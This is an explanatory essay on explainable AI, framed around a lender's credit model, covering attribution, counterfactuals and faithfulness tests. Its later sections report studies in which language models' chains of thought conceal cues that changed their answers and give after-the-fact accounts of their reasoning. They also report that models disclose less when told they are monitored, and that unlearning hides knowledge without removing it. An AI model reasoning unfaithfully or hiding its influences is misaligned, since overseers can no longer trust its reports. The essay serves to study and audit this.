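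If the teacher is very sure of itself, its probabilities look almost like plain labels. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them with a number T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the teacher's raw output for answer *i*. If the raw outputs are 4 for refusal and 0 for a loan, the probability of refusal is 98% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 4. Raising T helps only up to a point. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) warns that distillation loses its purpose when the teacher is too accurate and confident.

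A distilled model explains something only if people can read it. If the lender's student model must be linear, training it on the scores produces 85 − 40D − 20M again, so distillation overlaps with fitting a surrogate. If the student can also include a term for each pair of features, it recovers the lender's formula exactly.

The student can also replace the teacher. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, did this with a network that recognised handwritten digits. The network was right 99.21% of the time, compared with 94.45% for a decision tree trained directly on the data and 96.76% for one trained with the network's help. On a dataset of printed letters, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, far below the teachers' 95.9%. A lender that switched to such a tree would have reasons drawn from the model it uses, but would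 make more mistakes than with the network.

The trees are also less readable than the name suggests, because each branch depends on a weighted sum of all the inputs. For an image, Frosst and Hinton can display those weights as a picture, but for a loan application with a hundred features, each branch would have a list of a hundred weights.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) adapted distillation in *Distill-and-Compare* for outsiders who have a model's past scores but can't query it. They trained one readable model to imitate the scores and a second, of the same type, to predict the actual outcomes. Differences between the two suggest where the black box departs from the evidence. They checked the first step on a simple weapon-possession score whose formula they knew. The imitating model correctly gave three features 3, 1 and 1 points and the others none.

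Tan and colleagues then studied loans that Lending Club, an online lender, made from 2007 to 2011. In the model of real outcomes, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the American housing crisis, than it did later. In the imitation of Lending Club's scores, the effect was much smaller. The researchers suggest that the company may have updated its model slowly, although they can't rule out other explanations.

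The approach fails when the data lacks a feature the black box used. None of the models tested, however complex, could imitate COMPAS with an error below about 2 points on its ten-point scale. A statistical test also suggested that ProPublica's data was missing at least one important feature.

An applicant can immediately use the extracted rule that high debt leads to refusal. A loan officer can use a distilled scorecard to anticipate decisions before submitting an application. A developer can compare the scorecard with real repayments to identify places to look for faults. These simple models omit whatever didn't fit them. For example, the lender's rule doesn't show that some refused applicants came much closer to approval than others.

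### Examples and counterfactuals

People often explain a category by pointing to a typical member. **Prototypes** do this for a dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes on their own are rarely enough, and add **criticisms**, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, looks for the prototypes that minimise a measure of mismatch:

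Mismatch = average similarity within the data − 2 × average similarity between the data and the prototypes + average similarity within the prototypes

The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble the data, and the last term penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

In the lender example, two files have a similarity of 1 if they are identical, ½ if they differ in one feature and ¼ if they differ in both. The average similarity within the data is then 0.5625. If the analyst wants two prototypes, choosing the clean file and the file with both problems gives a mismatch of 0.0625, while choosing two files that differ in only one feature gives 0.1875. The method would therefore choose two files that differ in both features. The two files with a single problem each would work equally well, because all four combinations are equally common.

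Suppose the method picks the clean file, which scored 80, and the file with both problems, which scored 20. A new loan officer who saw only these might conclude that the lender refuses people only when they have both problems. The two remaining files are the criticisms. One of them has high debt but a clean payment record, and the lender refused it with a score of 50, so she would learn from it that one problem can be enough for a refusal.

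A developer could use criticisms to find unusual cases for testing. But the method compares applicants' features without using the lender's model, so it doesn't explain why the typical and unusual cases got their scores. Someone else's file would confuse a refused applicant as much as it explained the decision, and the lender would have to protect the other person's privacy.

A **counterfactual** answers her more directly by describing a small change that would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues search for the altered case *x′* that solves

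min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a result that differs from the desired one, *y′*. The second measures the distance from the real case *x*. In practice, the analyst keeps raising λ until the result is close enough to *y′*. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies:

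d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between applicants' values and the median value. Adding up absolute changes favours solutions that alter only a few features, and such solutions are easier to explain.

For the lender, *f* is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, so *y′* is 1. If there are equal numbers of each kind of applicant, both features have a MAD of ½, so changing either one adds 2 to the distance.

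| Change to the applicant's file | Score | Decision | Distance | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | refusal | 0 | λ |
| Clean payment record | 50 | refusal | 2 | λ + 2 |
| Low debt | 70 | loan | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 80 | loan | 4 | 4 |

When λ is greater than 2, low debt has the smallest total. The letter could then read, "You scored 20. With low debt and everything else the same, you would have scored 70 and received the loan."

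Small choices in the set-up can spoil this result. If the analyst used the score as *f* and 60 as the target, low debt and a clean payment record would tie, because 70 and 50 are both 10 points from 60. If more than half of all applicants had low debt, the MAD for debt would be zero, and the distance formula would not work without a substitute.

The search also has to produce a case that could exist. Wachter and colleagues point out that almost the same mathematics produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that people can barely see but that completely change a classifier's answer. Similarly, a lender could tell an applicant to halve her debt while keeping the same savings, even though she would need those savings to pay it off.

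A counterfactual can reveal that a model depends on something it shouldn't. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, so the predictions for those students depended on it. But race may have affected a prediction even if the counterfactual doesn't change race, because the search returns only one of the ways to change the prediction.

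Of all these methods, counterfactuals give an applicant the most useful answer for the least effort, since she doesn't need to understand the model. The nearest change may be one she can't make, such as being older, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals. A loan officer could use them to see how far an applicant is from approval. Developers can use them to find individual faults, but Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is generally better for detecting systematic bias. Counterfactuals also don't show the applicant how the model weighs debt in general, and they may not hold next year, when the lender may be using a different model.

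## Do explanations report what the model actually did?

An explanation method always produces an answer, and a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. The lender can check its model's predictions by waiting to see who repays, but it can't check the explanations against anything, because its log records each application and score but not the true reason for the score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, note that people who use these methods usually don't have access to the true importance of each feature.

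Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Researchers have devised several tests for it, but the tests can give conflicting results. One cause of these conflicts appears even in the lender's two-feature formula, which is fully visible.

### Three answers about one refusal

The refused applicant has high debt and a missed payment, and scored 20. A reference applicant with neither problem scores 80. An analyst could measure the effect of each problem in three ways:

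| Method | Debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one problem from the refused applicant | 70 − 20 = 50 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 80 |
| Add one problem to the reference applicant | 80 − 50 = 30 | 80 − 70 = 10 | 40 |
| Shapley values | 40 | 20 | 60 |

All of these figures are calculated correctly. Removing a problem shows how many points the refused applicant would gain by fixing only that problem, while adding one shows how many points someone with a clean file would lose. The Shapley values divide the 60-point gap between the two applicants among the problems.

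The answers differ in how they count the extra 20 points that the formula subtracts for having both problems. Removal counts them in full against each problem, addition leaves them out, and the Shapley values assign half to each. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) calls these full, pure and partial effects. It traces disagreement between methods to such interactions and to how each method handles features that depend on each other, as postcode and debt might.

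Debt comes first in every row, so a letter with one reason would be the same whichever method the lender used. With more features, the order can change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a higher score means a higher risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

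Removing one factor at a time isn't always better. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two problems is present. When both are present, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would give each a score of zero.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be faithful is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. For example, nobody can test the line "debt: 40 points" in a letter to an applicant without knowing what it means. It could mean that she would gain 40 points by clearing her debt, which would be false, or that debt accounts for 40 points of the gap, which would be true.

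### Deleting inputs

An analyst can test an explanation by deleting some of the model's inputs and running the model again. Shanklin and colleagues examine two versions of this test, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020. To measure comprehensiveness, the analyst deletes the inputs the explanation names, and a large drop in the output supports the explanation. To measure sufficiency, the analyst keeps only those inputs, and a small drop supports it.

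The two tests can pick opposite winners. In the example above, an applicant with all four problems scores 9.5 points more than someone with none. Compare an explanation that names only credit use with one that names only delinquency:

| Named factor | Drop when the analyst deletes it | Drop when she keeps only it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 4 | 9.5 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 6.5 |

The explanation based on credit use scores better on comprehensiveness, while the one based on delinquency scores better on sufficiency. A developer could therefore make either explanation look better by reporting only the test that favors it.

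The analyst also has to replace what she deletes. In an image, she might fill the gap with noise or a plausible patch of background. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on the replacement. The altered image may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output might change because the image is strange and not because the deleted part mattered. A procedure called ROAR addresses this by retraining the model without the deleted inputs, but it then tests a different model.

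*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes, within a stated tolerance, and if developers have trained the model to handle inputs altered in that way. This fixes the test for new models whose developers plan for it, but not for a network the lender already uses.

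### Randomising the model

Another test replaces the model's weights with random numbers and checks whether the explanations change. If the lender did this to its whole network and its letters still gave the same reasons, the letters could not have been describing the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They randomised the weights of trained classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original.

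Maps made from plain gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each pixel) and from GradCAM changed a lot, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM didn't change, however badly the researchers had damaged the model. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores became scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself. Someone who only looked at the map could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

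In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The maps that failed the tests closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier.

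A saliency method that fails the weight-randomisation test can't help anyone debug a model. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. The result can also depend on how researchers randomise the weights (*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, 2021).

Later work has confirmed that the test is useful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), it exposed a weakness in a method called SplitLRP. Randomising three layers of a network left the rank correlation between the old and new maps at about 1.00.

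### Planting a known rule

Researchers can also generate data from a rule they choose, which gives them the missing record of the true reason. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used data containing variables that are unrelated to the outcome but improve predictions when combined with others. For instance, one sensor might measure temperature plus some interference, and a second only the interference. The second sensor reveals nothing about the temperature by itself, but subtracting its reading from the first sensor's gives a more accurate temperature.

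Several explanation methods marked such variables as important. The paper treats this as a failure, since a doctor who saw an irrelevant measurement high on the list might wrongly lose trust in the model. But a model that subtracts the interference does use the second sensor, so the explanation would be faithful to the model even though it might mislead someone about the disease. A rule planted in the data is a fair test of faithfulness only if the model has learned that rule.

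Attribution methods had mediocre results in two studies from 2026. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) benchmarked methods on synthetic data and found none that was best in all conditions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. In one of its two set-ups, the scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects (0.26) and almost not at all with their direction (−0.05). The match was weaker when the researchers intervened on the whole text instead of its last token (a word or part of a word), so the results of this test also depend on its design.

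### How often methods disagree

Without an agreed test, practitioners often run several methods and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always did this and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers, because the methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down.

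Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets:

- **Defendants.** For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.
- **Loan applicants.** The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features, than on the COMPAS data, which has seven.
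- **News articles.** Among the top 11 words, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.
- **Photographs.** LIME and SHAP agreed well about which patches of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The researchers showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When the explanations conflicted, participants chose SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and a method called Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because the most useful explanations are often surprising. A developer who expected the wolf classifier to look at the animals might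 have rejected the explanation that pointed to the snow.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore represents 12 of the 14. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result is consistent with the lack of any accepted test.

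Some of these conflicts are harmless because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, but a data scientist who picks a favourite method may not know which of these she has measured. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning but adds that explanations can agree and all be wrong. That possibility also limits the solution in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which trains models so that explanation methods agree about them.

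### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Suppose the lender had a network with income as its only feature. An applicant scores 40 and the average applicant scores 60, so income's SHAP value is the whole difference, −20. She can't tell from this value whether earning slightly more would raise her score. If her score and the average stayed the same, the value would be −20 whether the network's curve sloped upwards, sloped downwards or was flat near her income.

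Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

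The theorem also requires three assumptions. The feature must vary continuously, though according to the paper a similar proof would work for features with more than a few possible values. The baseline must include values outside the range the question is about. The model must come from a class rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, a condition that ordinary neural networks can meet.

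Under these assumptions, for any attribution score and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the class has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of doing better than a guess:

Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose a test uses the score to decide whether a small pay rise would help. Sensitivity is the test's worst success rate among models where the rise would help, and specificity is its worst success rate among models where the rise wouldn't. If sensitivity is 90%, specificity is at most 10%. Tossing a biased coin that lands on "yes" 90% of the time does just as well.

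The theorem shows that a feature's SHAP value alone isn't enough to reliably predict what a small change in that feature would do in a complex model. It doesn't imply that the value is miscalculated or that such predictions always fail. It doesn't cover linear models, which these methods describe correctly, and it doesn't apply directly to the lender's two-feature formula, because each feature has only two possible values.

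Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output depended on that feature, and checked these predictions by running altered copies of each case through the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

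The altered copies suggest a remedy, which is to test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An applicant who asks about one change to one feature needs far fewer runs.

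Other researchers have repaired attributions by changing what they describe. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for some simple functions, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. The lender could report that debt and the missed payment together took away 60 points, without splitting the 20 points they share. Herbinger and colleagues instead divide the data into regions where interactions and dependence between features matter less. Among the lender's applicants with a missed payment, the formula becomes 70 − 50D, so all three methods from the first table give debt 50 points. They give it 30 among applicants without one. Real data rarely divides so neatly, and an explanation with too many regions is no longer simple.

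The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions and offers a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist can't make an attribution answer the applicant's question, but it would help a reader see that the attribution answers a different one.

### When the lender retrains its model

Even an explanation that is faithful to one model may not hold for another equally good one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider collinear features, which carry much of the same information. Suppose two equally good models rank income and the ratio of debt to income in opposite orders. Any method must then contradict one of the models, give a different ranking for each, or call the two features tied. Caraker and colleagues turned this argument into a computer-checked proof that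 no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every feature) at once. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Their remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 models trained on the same data, which reduces reversals to below 1% but leaves some features tied. The average would help a regulator who wants to know what generally matters in such models, but it is less useful to an applicant who was refused, because only one of those models was used to decide her case.

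*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have very different attributions, especially when one was built from decision trees and the other was linear. Both attributions can still be faithful, since two models can reach the same decision in different ways. But the lender's choice of model can change the reason an applicant receives, even if it doesn't change the decision.

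### Approximate explanations with a stated scope

One defence of these methods is that every explanation simplifies, and an approximate one is still useful if people know its limits. For example, a loan officer can safely use the straight-line surrogate 85 − 40D − 20M in place of the lender's formula to predict decisions, because the surrogate's 5-point errors never change a decision.

A lender using the same surrogate might tell applicants by letter that clearing a missed payment adds 20 points. That would be wrong for every applicant, because it adds 30 for those with high debt and 10 for those with low debt. The lender could correct the letter to "20 points, give or take 10", or better, to "30 points for applicants with high debt". The defence therefore works if the stated scope covers how people use the explanation and someone has measured the error for that use.

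Measuring the error is harder for a network with a hundred features. If a simple rule matched the network's decisions on 95% of a sample, an applicant couldn't tell whether she was among the other 5%. The lender could often find out by rerunning her application with the change its letter suggests. Sarpong and Commey also warn that people can make explanations misleading on purpose.

The defence is strongest for developers, who can treat an explanation as a hint and test it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticises the whole field but acknowledges that explanations have helped with debugging. A misleading explanation may waste a developer's afternoon, but it may lead an applicant to spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

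## Can a language model's reasons be read from its words or its internals?

Suppose the lender replaces its network with a large language model, a neural network that produces text. The model reads an applicant's whole file, including her bank statements and a letter from her employer, and writes a one-page recommendation to approve or refuse the loan. Most explanation methods in the 2018 surveys don't suit this model because they assume a fixed list of features and a single output.

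*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model takes in text as tokens, which can be words, word fragments or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. If the file has 2,000 tokens and the recommendation has 400, a feature attribution for every output token would contain 800,000 scores, not counting the effect of each output token on later ones. A partial dependence plot needs a feature that every applicant has, such as debt, but the 57th token might be part of a street name in one file and part of a salary in the next. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that changes the recommendation, but a small edit to text can greatly change its meaning. Inserting "not" into "has missed a payment", for example, adds one token but reverses the applicant's payment record.

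The lender could avoid some of these problems by looking only at whether the model recommends a loan or a refusal. LIME could then delete words from the file and record how the recommendation changes, as it did for the classifier that sorted messages about religion. But this would not explain why the model wrote the rest of the page, including the reasons it gives.

A language model's stated reasons are also hard to place in the older taxonomies of explanation. Shapley values come from a separate procedure, whereas a language model can write its own account in prose. If it does so after the decision, the account is post-hoc but comes from the same black box that it describes. If it writes its reasoning first, that reasoning becomes input for the tokens that follow, so it is both a description of the calculation and a step in it, a combination for which the 2018 taxonomies have no category.

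### What the model writes before it answers

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues with introducing the technique, which made models much better at reasoning tasks. Early researchers focused mainly on performance and hardly considered whether the written steps were faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains before answering.

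*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out what a chain needs in order to be faithful:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** the chain captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

If the lender's model marks down Southside applicants but writes only about their debts, its chain of thought is incomplete. Researchers usually test for such omissions by adding something to the prompt that might sway the answer, then checking whether it appears in the chain.

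Turpin and colleagues did so in 2023. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing cues to prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains never mentioned them. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar test on two reasoning models. Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public, in four steps:

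1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of those chains acknowledge the hint.

| Study | Model | Chains that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
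| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice in the table, with very different rates. Young suggests that his hints were blunter, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the provider may have updated the model. The choice of judge does affect the rate. On the same 10,276 cases, one classifier found acknowledgement in 69.7% and another in 82.6%. Because disclosure rates depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, the table doesn't show that models became more candid between 2025 and 2026.

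The share of chains that mentioned the hint also varied widely with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for an illicitly obtained answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. If that pattern holds for loans, a branch manager's opinion in the file might influence the decision without being mentioned.

Whether people read the chain or only the final answer matters even more. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers, according to a rough keyword count. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An applicant who receives the recommendation without the chain would miss most of what the chain discloses.

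In these tests the hint is part of the question, but deployed models often fetch their own information. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models material that conveyed a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model stated this less often when the material came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. Every model also stated it less often when it had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. These findings are relevant to the lender's model, which would work mostly from fetched records.

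A chain of thought can mislead even when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes models that answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. Some commercial models did this at rates of up to 13%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Claude's low rate here is consistent with its poor result in the table, because Anthropic counted only cases in which a hint had already changed the answer, while these questions contained no hints.

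The 2025 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The completeness condition rules this out, so the dispute is partly about which conditions faithfulness requires.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning steps. They took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on a set of maths problems and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Changing numbers did 16 times as much damage on difficult arithmetic as on the easier problems, so the kind of alteration doesn't explain the difference.

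On easy tasks, the model usually gets the right answer even when the chain contains an error, either by ignoring the error or by correcting it. Jia and Mu couldn't cleanly separate those two cases because the split depended heavily on how they instructed the judge. Their three models are also small, and the one trained for reasoning showed a weaker pattern.

### Tracing a calculation inside the model

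Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model instead of its words. Anthropic (2023) considered individual processing units, called neurons, a poor basis for human understanding because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, therefore studied a substitute for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models:

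1. Train a replacement model that imitates the original but swaps its neurons for about 30 million "features". A feature here is a pattern of internal activity, not an item of input like debt. Each one is active only occasionally, and many match a recognisable concept.
2. Label the features by reading the texts that activate them.
3. For one prompt, work out which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
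4. Remove the minor connections and group similar features. What remains is a simplified picture of a circuit, a set of connected features that together perform some task.
5. Suppress or swap those features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

When Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph runs from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

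The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other handles only the last digits, using the memorised fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. Yet the graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same parallel paths. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to give explanations by simulating those in its training text, but learns to add by a different process. A letter from the lender's model could be wrong in the same way if it gave the reasons that refusal letters usually give.

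A model's words and internals sometimes match. In another example, the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention, and the model's written rationale also named preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of a different condition.

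The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also take the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, as given.

A circuit found in one model may not exist in another. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating it, a method they call the "Clock" algorithm. Their account may be right about those models even if a different account is right about another model.

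More worryingly, some circuits may not exist. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Saliency maps had the same problem. Step 5 of the procedure provides some protection, but Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

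### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several teams argued that researchers had stopped using neurons as a unit of analysis too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as learned features do. They traced circuits directly on neurons, which removes the need for a replacement model and the errors it introduces.

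In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to establish the older view. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

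The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on it because it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what "one job" means. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which might be one job or several.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer evidence because it tests whether descriptions of neurons predict what activates them. AI agents wrote a description of what each neuron does. Given these descriptions, another model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. Some neurons still had several unrelated functions.

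*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron was active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it contributed the name "John" in both cases. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

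A person might understand every neuron a language model needs for a prediction and still have far too many to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

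### What an auditor, a developer and an applicant could do

An auditor could search the lender's stored chains for mentions of Southside. If applicants' postcodes had caused 100 refusals and the chains disclosed this 25% of the time, she would find 25 cases, enough to start an investigation. But if she found none, she couldn't clear the lender without knowing the disclosure rate for postcodes in particular. She would do better to submit paired applications that differ only in postcode, as she did with the older network, and repeat each pair because a language model may give different answers to the same file.

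With access to the weights, she could look for problems that neither the chains nor her test cases reveal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. They also found that most of the methods they examined for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. An audit of a frontier developer that tests only a model's answers can therefore miss knowledge the model still has.

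A developer can read a chain of thought quickly and can often tell from it where a fault might lie. She can then suppress the relevant neurons or features to see whether the fault disappears. Neither method makes the model comprehensible in the sense used so far, because nobody can work out its output for a new file by reading its neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

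Some researchers use a model's internal activity to check its written reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put that activity into words at each token of the chain of thought, then trained a classifier on these descriptions to detect how and where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. A developer could use such a tool to decide which chains of thought to examine more closely.

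The applicant is the least able to check the model's reasons. She can't inspect neurons, and an attribution graph would mean nothing to her. She can understand the reasons in a plain-English recommendation, but she can't tell whether they are accurate. If the stated reason is her debt, the lender can rerun her file with the debt removed, as with the older network, but the lender has to repeat the test several times and tell her how often the model recommended a loan.

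### When imperfect reasoning is still worth reading

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that chains of thought may remain useful for monitoring even if they don't mirror the model's internal calculation, as long as they correlate with the behaviour that people want to catch.

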